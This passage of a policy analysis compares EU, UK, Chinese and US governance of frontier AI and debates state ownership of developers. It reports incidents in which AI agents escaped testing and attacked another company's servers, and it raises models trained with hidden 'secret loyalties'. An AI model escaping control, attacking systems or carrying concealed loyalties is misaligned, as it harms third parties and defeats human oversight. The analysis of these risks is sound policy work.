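The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler calls its earlier approach to developers very cooperative.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder case for the Commission. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, met the EU's panel of independent scientific experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of AI agents. Five days later Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

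Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step after the requests for information, although several news outlets called the inquiry an investigation.

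The Act may not apply to these incidents, because they happened during tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official accepted this, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree.

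There are arguments for both sides in the text. Article 2 also states that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent attacking another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attack. The Commission's reading would close an obvious gap, since an escaped model can do as much harm as a released one, but a court might still decide that closing it requires new legislation.

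*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which looks too broad given the same exclusion. The Commission can ask a developer for information then, but its legal power to inspect a model that has never left the laboratory is doubtful.

Virkkunen shares some of the American administration's suspicion of developers. She said that warnings about human extinction might be part of the companies' marketing. But she said a company that believes its system is very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. David Sacks used a similar suspicion to argue against new rules, whereas Virkkunen was defending existing ones.

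### Why Europe delayed other rules

In the same summer that it began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, the EU postponed another large part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. These uses include choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and controlling medical devices. An amending law known as the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of these duties were due to begin. It delayed them until 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

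The delay was partly practical, because companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply, but it was also political. In June 2025 Sweden's conservative prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause, and that November the French and German governments asked for a one-year delay. European manufacturers had lobbied for a delay, and the Trump administration was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. It is hard to separate the effects of these pressures.

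Centre-left, liberal and Green members of the European Parliament criticised early drafts of the Commission's plans, while conservatives received them more warmly. But the Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Six of its political groups have more than 45 members, so none of the six can have opposed the text as a bloc. European parties disagree about how much regulation business can bear, but safety did not become one side's cause as a result.

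Agreement depended partly on a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These maximum fines are more than twice those for a frontier developer that neglects catastrophic risks. The German Marshall Fund notes that measures against sexual deepfakes also have cross-party support in the United States, where Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025.

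The EU and the United States have also diverged on treaties. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in May 2026, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The United States signed it in 2024, under the Biden administration, but has not ratified it. The convention exempts national security and gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies, so ratification does little to restrain frontier developers.

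### Britain moved from safety to security without a party fight

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, just after joining the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit declaration. The timing makes the change look like an attempt to please Washington, but the new name also matched the institute's narrower remit, and the government had already decided to put more weight on economic growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, a week before Trump took office, concentrated on computing power, investment and the use of AI in public services.

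Governments outside the United States also moved away from the word "safety". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the German Marshall Fund, the United States stayed in the network, along with eight other countries and the EU. The summits that followed Bletchley Park dropped the word too. Paris held an AI Action Summit, and New Delhi held an AI Impact Summit. American party politics probably sped up this change, but it can't be the only cause, because governments everywhere also wanted a share of AI investment.

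Britain has signed non-binding agreements with several frontier developers. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. It signed another with OpenAI in July, which covered public services, possible investment in British data centres and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. In December it agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind on scientific research, public services and safety.

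These agreements make the British government a potential customer, a promoter and a tester of the same companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology handles much of this work and also houses the institute, so a finding that threatened a large investment would put two of the department's aims in conflict.

American politics can also disrupt the British plans. In November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He said this at a press conference, not in a formal rule, and might not act on it. If he did, Britain would lose much of what it hoped to gain from its agreements.

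Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. No frontier AI bill had followed by early December 2026.

Ministers have not given one full explanation for delaying the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, had repeatedly defied the government by voting to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they trained on. Ministers have also argued that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, which makes a law aimed at developers seem less urgent.

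Ministers may also fear that new legal duties would make developers less willing to give the institute early access to their models. They may think that a medium-sized market has little influence over American companies, which could release their models elsewhere first. Both explanations are plausible but harder to prove than the earlier ones.

Party conflict doesn't explain the delay. Labour won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, so it could have passed a bill without opposition votes. There was also support in other parties. The previous Conservative government had founded the institute, and a Conservative peer, Chris Holmes, has twice introduced his own AI regulation bill. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties supported a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The failure to pass a law despite broad agreement and a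 large majority resembles what happened in California, where Democrats held nearly all the power but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047.

### How China steers its developers

The Chinese government can stop a developer from offering a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025.

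A 2024 technical standard requires developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check samples of the model's answers. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Forbidden content includes discrimination, false information and calls to overthrow the state. Much of this is political censorship, which is very different from testing whether a model could escape human control. The standard gives developers clearer criteria than Howard Lutnick gave Anthropic in June 2026, though it leaves officials considerable discretion over what counts as harmful.

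China's 2023 rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or for research. They regulate services, so it is less clear how far they restrict a developer that publishes an open-weight model. The Chinese system is therefore only a partial precedent for an American official who wants to stop a dangerous model before anyone can copy it.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, traced the ideas behind these rules to the Communist Party's leaders, but also to scholars, companies, journalists and competing agencies. China therefore has policy disputes, but no opposition party can campaign on them. The issue is hardly politicised in de Wilde's sense, because the public cannot freely press competing demands on the government.

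The Chinese state also helps fund the industry. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and local governments have bought stakes in developers such as Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai. State-linked investors hold 1% of a major ByteDance subsidiary and can appoint a director. DeepSeek, however, grew out of a private hedge fund.

Limits on travel are harder to document. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and Beijing has not published a general travel rule for AI staff. The reports are plausible, since Chinese officials would have reason to fear that staff might reveal secrets, take jobs abroad or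 be arrested. But they can't show how many researchers the limits affect.

Chinese leaders have spoken more about AI's dangers since 2023. In a July 2024 plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety, and a national committee published a safety framework that September. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told senior party leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warnings and emergency plans. A second version of the framework, published in September 2025, gave more attention to loss of human control. Sheehan argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about catastrophic risk had spread among Chinese elites, though its influence on policy was uncertain.

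Translation adds to that uncertainty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who uses it may mean a rogue model, a foreign hacker or a threat to party rule. China also could not copy Britain's change from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" without choosing different terms. The wording of speeches is better evidence of what leaders consider acceptable to discuss than of how carefully Chinese developers test their models.

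### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, in the first known AI talks between the two countries under Trump's second administration. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

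After Xi's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced on 25 and 26 September that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their two statements largely match. The United States promised another exchange "by November", and China promised an exchange "in November".

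The United States and China differed more over vocabulary. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using "artificial intelligence".

An incident channel could help in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone in Washington could quickly explain. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to make its own developers report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. The United States still has no general federal requirement to report such incidents, so an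 American official might have to explain one that the developer hasn't disclosed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control, according to state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The United States had not published its own account of the meeting by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

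On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. Trump did not say what the guardrails would require or when negotiators would write them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about military AI, but his two descriptions of the agreement could imply very different limits. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the second might allow it once a person had started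 the operation.

No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The White House did put in writing a narrower but clearer agreement from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

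The talks continued despite a worsening dispute over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP he thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in America's lead, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

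A deal with Xi would address one of Trump's objections to regulation, that it would give China the lead, because the limits would also bind China. It could also let him accept some guardrails without conceding that Democrats or Anthropic were right. But a promise between two presidents does not bind American developers unless Congress or an agency acts on it.

### The four governments compared

| Government | Roles taken | Do parties divide over safety? | Who can stop a release? |
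|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Customer, tester, promoter; gatekeeper in some cases | Politicians do, though both parties are split internally; voters divide much less | The Commerce Department, if export law applies |
| European Union | Tester and funder; gatekeeper after release | They disagree over the cost and timing of rules, but large cross-party majorities have passed them | No prior approval needed; the Commission can seek a model's restriction or withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses |
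| United Kingdom | Customer, tester, promoter | Little; support for a frontier law crosses party lines | No authority has a specific power over frontier models |
| China | Gatekeeper for public services, promoter, funder, part-owner of some developers | No opposition party can contest the policy | The internet regulator, for public services; its power over open-weight releases is less clear |

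## Should governments own or run frontier AI projects?

The US government does not own or run any frontier developer, but the idea won some unlikely supporters in 2026. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, Sam Altman reportedly floated a 5% government stake, and Trump said he might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A government can get much of what supporters of ownership want, including revenue, better security and military access, without running a company. A single national project would do more to end the race between American developers, but it would also give one president more power over AI.

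| Form of involvement | Who owns the developer | What the government gains | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure and data | Private investors | Research results and the use of companies' models | Under way in the Genesis Mission |
| Public shares | Mostly private investors | Part of the company's value; control only if the shares carry votes or a veto | In place at Intel; under discussion for AI developers |
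| Control through security rules | Private investors | A say over security, access and release | Partly in place since June |
| Merged national project | Possibly still private investors | Power over what the project trains and who may use it | A proposal since 2024 |
| Full nationalisation | The state | Control of everything the developer does | A proposal from parts of the left |

### The Genesis Mission

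Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to use AI to speed up scientific research. The Department of Energy leads it. After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in support such as computing power and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. Project teams usually keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them (MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*).

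The administration has compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but Congress has not funded it on that scale. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's calculation that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output at its peak, or about $100 billion a year today. A Senate draft for 2027 offered Genesis at most $468 million, less than 0.5% of that. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says money limits its impact. He also denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

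Genesis makes the government a research partner of the frontier developers but gives officials no say over how those companies train or protect their own models.

### Shares in the companies

The model for public stakes is Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025, days after calling for its chief executive to resign, Trump announced that the government would put $8.9 billion into the company for about 10% of its shares. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants that officials had already awarded but not paid, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The government got no seat on Intel's board. It has more control over U.S. Steel, where it holds a "golden share" that is worth far less than the Intel stake but lets it veto some corporate decisions.

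The Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress had not approved the strategy. Cato's Tad DeHaven compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the libertarian Republican Rand Paul and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer united in opposing such deals.

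Altman reportedly proposed that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a public fund (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's own contribution would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in the autumn. Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A person familiar with the matter had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed ownership with the administration.

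Trump's officials disagreed about how to use any shares. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted them to fund savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reported that by December Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia and Bessent was warning against it.

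Nvidia is the clearest example of the referee problem. The Commerce Department decides which chips the company may sell to China, and every new restriction would lower the value of the government's shares. Trump also personally holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia stock, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

Sanders's bill would go much further by imposing a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares to a public fund, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would then be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American.

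Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together provide only about $1.2 trillion, even at the valuation OpenAI was seeking, so most of the fund would have to come from other companies that sell AI, presumably including Google and Microsoft. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. It also noted that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns no more than 10% of any public company.

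The bill is also hard to reconcile with Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Voters who received $1,000 a year from the fund would have a reason to oppose anything that cut the value of AI companies. If the aim is only to share the money, a tax would do that without giving officials a vote on company decisions. Shares have one advantage over a profits tax, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in June while their valuations rose. Non-voting shares would let the fund benefit from that rise without giving politicians control, but the government would still own part of the companies it regulates.

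### Control without ownership

Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that the US government would probably not need to buy the developers. It expected officials to gradually add policies as their national security worries grew, until regulation became hard to distinguish from nationalisation, a process it called "soft nationalisation". The group was forecasting this, not recommending it, and saw total nationalisation as a last resort.

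Events in 2026 fit the forecast fairly well. The administration used export controls, early testing and a voluntary accord to influence developers, and no company changed ownership. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that when an interviewer asked Michael about government ownership in September, he answered "I hope not." He later defended export controls as a way to keep developers in line, so he evidently thinks the government can get what it wants from them without owning shares.

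The US government could take this approach much further by using the Defense Production Act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the law lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. If the government reserved most advanced computing power for its own AGI project, nobody else could train a frontier model, although private investors would still own the companies.

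No president has used the law in that way. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* says it is usually used to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Courts might also object. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

### Proposals for a national project

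Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a merged project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the government would be "at the helm" one way or another, and that the leading developers would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He thought private start-ups could not keep superintelligence from Chinese spies or provide a responsible chain of command for it.

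In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in the first of its 32 recommendations (MeriTalk). The commission mainly wanted long-term contracts and funding for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, although the comparison suggests a government laboratory. The government would become a very large customer, and the companies could remain rivals.

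*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) made the security case more strongly, claiming that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. There is little public evidence for such a broad claim. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets, but the secrets concerned chips and computing systems rather than a finished model.

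The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation because he sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control (Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). Three days later he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant expropriation, not a rescue for investors. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying Anthropic at its last reported valuation and OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking would cost about $2.4 trillion, roughly a third of annual federal spending.

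Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, suspects that AI developers would welcome state involvement. In Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), he says they want to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances as open-weight models undercut them. Neither Altman nor Amodei has asked for nationalisation, and Palantir has its own interest in how Washington buys software. Even so, a state owner could easily end up covering losses that investors should bear, so any takeover would need to settle who pays for past harm.

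So far, Aschenbrenner's political predictions have not come true. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found in May 2026 that there had been no merger, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions are for 2027 or later, so he could still be right.

### Would one project be more secure?

The security argument depends on the claims that hostile states will try to steal model weights (a model's trained parameters), that companies can't stop a determined intelligence service alone, that the government can, and that it can protect one project better than several. The first two claims are plausible, and a single site would have fewer entrances to guard.

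Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions whether a single project would be more secure. A project that absorbed every American developer might have more people and buildings to secure than any company has now, and it would be a more tempting target. The government could instead set strict security standards for several companies or help them comply. Forethought thinks model weights would probably be harder to steal from a single project, but can't tell whether that would outweigh the extra effort China would put into stealing them.

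Government security is probably better than a start-up's, but state ownership would not guarantee that a frontier AI project's secrets stay safe. The Manhattan Project was one of the most closely guarded programmes of its time, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave its plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 closely followed it. More recently, hackers published cyber tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and criminals and foreign states used them in attacks around the world in 2017.

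### Would it end the race?

Developers that fear a competitor will release first have a reason to cut corners on safety. The best argument for merging developers into one project is that it would remove domestic competitors. Teams inside the project might still compete for computing power and promotion, but they would not lose customers by waiting.

Competition also has safety benefits that a merger would remove. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to examine each other's models. For example, Amazon, which develops its own models, found the jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Regulation could slow all the companies down while keeping them separate, but lobbying or a veto could block it.

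A government-run project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. If the United States leads by six months, it can pause for up to six months before a dangerous step without falling behind. If pooling American computing power extended the lead to a year, the possible pause would double. But if China responded by merging its own developers and made up the extra six months, the United States would have no more time to pause than before.

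Merging several companies, clearing their staff for secret work and building secure sites could also easily take longer than the American lead lasts. Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models suggests that this lead may be only a few months. Many of the staff are foreign nationals, whom a classified project might exclude altogether.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps to create the danger described. This is hard to test because China has its own reasons to compete. But a public American crash programme would give Chinese officials who wanted their own a stronger case, and American politicians who had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it awkward to pause.

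### Who would hold the power?

Supporters of public ownership say that elected governments should make the decisions about a technology this important, and that the military can't depend on a company that may refuse its requests. The democratic argument is a serious one, because voters didn't elect Altman or Amodei and can't remove them.

But the president would run a national project day to day, and Congress would find a classified one hard to supervise. Ackerman objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, but a confiscated company would belong to that same state. The military benefited from competition in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours. If the only frontier project failed or refused a task, commanders would have no alternative.

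Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. A single project would control more AI capability than any company does today, and no Western rival could match it or expose its abuses. Without that competition, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the White House. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent power, perhaps by training models with "secret loyalties" (hidden instructions to serve one person or faction), which fewer outside experts would be able to detect.

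The worst case depends on AI becoming powerful enough to make such a takeover possible. Even without AI that powerful, sole control of the best hacking and surveillance tools would give a president a large advantage over opponents. But private development might also concentrate power. If one company were going to win the race anyway, the choice would be between a public monopoly and a private one, and the public one would at least be accountable to courts and voters.

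Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", but says it is very uncertain about this and describes its work as a rough note. It suggests a well-designed single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish its risk analyses and limit its own political activity. These rules would be easier to abandon than competition, because the project could survive without them.

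Free-market critics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that calls for central control accompany every major revolution in information technology. That is a fair warning against panic, but it doesn't show that AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies.

### What nuclear history does and doesn't show

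Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Still, the Manhattan Project shows that a government can finance and organise a huge technical programme quickly, and that it can own a project without staffing all of it with civil servants. The chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. A national AI project could use contractors in the same way, which would partly answer the objection that the government lacks the skills and salaries to run one.

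The comparison with the atomic bomb project fails because frontier AI is already a commercial product owned by private companies. The American government started the bomb project and controlled the technology from the outset, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out. A national AI project would have to take over working companies and decide what happened to their customers.

Military uses don't always lead to state ownership either. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives electricity, steel, computing and the internet as examples of technologies that armies need but mostly buy. The internet is a poor example because it grew out of a Pentagon-funded network, though the government later let private companies take it over.

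Civil nuclear power is a better guide to regulation. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over nuclear technology, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to build reactors under licence. The commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and critics said it put promotion first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two tasks to separate agencies. The same conflict would arise if one department owned shares in AI companies, promoted the industry and judged whether those companies' models were safe.

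The comparison with reactors fails on inspection. Uranium and plutonium are scarce, and inspectors can weigh them. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, and the copies are hard to find.

### An owner that changes party

A national AI project would get a new head whenever the presidency changed hands. Trump has already told agencies to buy only models that meet his standard of ideological neutrality. If the government owned the project, he could decide how its models were trained, and a Democratic successor could decide differently. Left-wing supporters of nationalisation would have to accept that their opponents would run the project about half the time, starting with Trump if it began soon. The same goes for Sanders's fund, although Democratic senators could refuse to confirm Trump's nominees.

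Changes of governing party can also be a safeguard. Voters can replace a president who runs the project badly, and each party has some reason not to build powers that it wouldn't want the other to inherit. But a new president can't undo the theft of model weights, and the safeguard fails altogether if the project helps the governing party stay in power.

Public trust in a government AI project would be weak from the start, since most Democrats and most Republicans already doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively. A change of president might reverse which party is more doubtful, as has happened since 2024, without the project ever winning the confidence of both.

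Safety staff would find it harder to object in a government project than at a private company. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon, criticise it publicly and win a free speech case in one court. A safety team inside the government would be more like the US testing centre, which lost a director after four days and reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. They can take some concerns to Congress or an inspector general, but if the work is secret, going to the press could be a crime.

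Congress could legislate some protection, such as fixed terms for the project's leaders and a right of access for outside evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Trump nevertheless dismissed one of its Democratic members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A golden share limited to security decisions would be more modest, since it would leave each company's safety team outside the government. However, officials could stretch the meaning of "security".

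Several governments could also own a project jointly, so that no single election could change its leadership. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project, though Forethought doesn't plan to continue the research. To ratify a treaty, the United States would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present and a president willing to share control with allies. Trump, who opposes even American data centres abroad, seems unlikely to agree to that.
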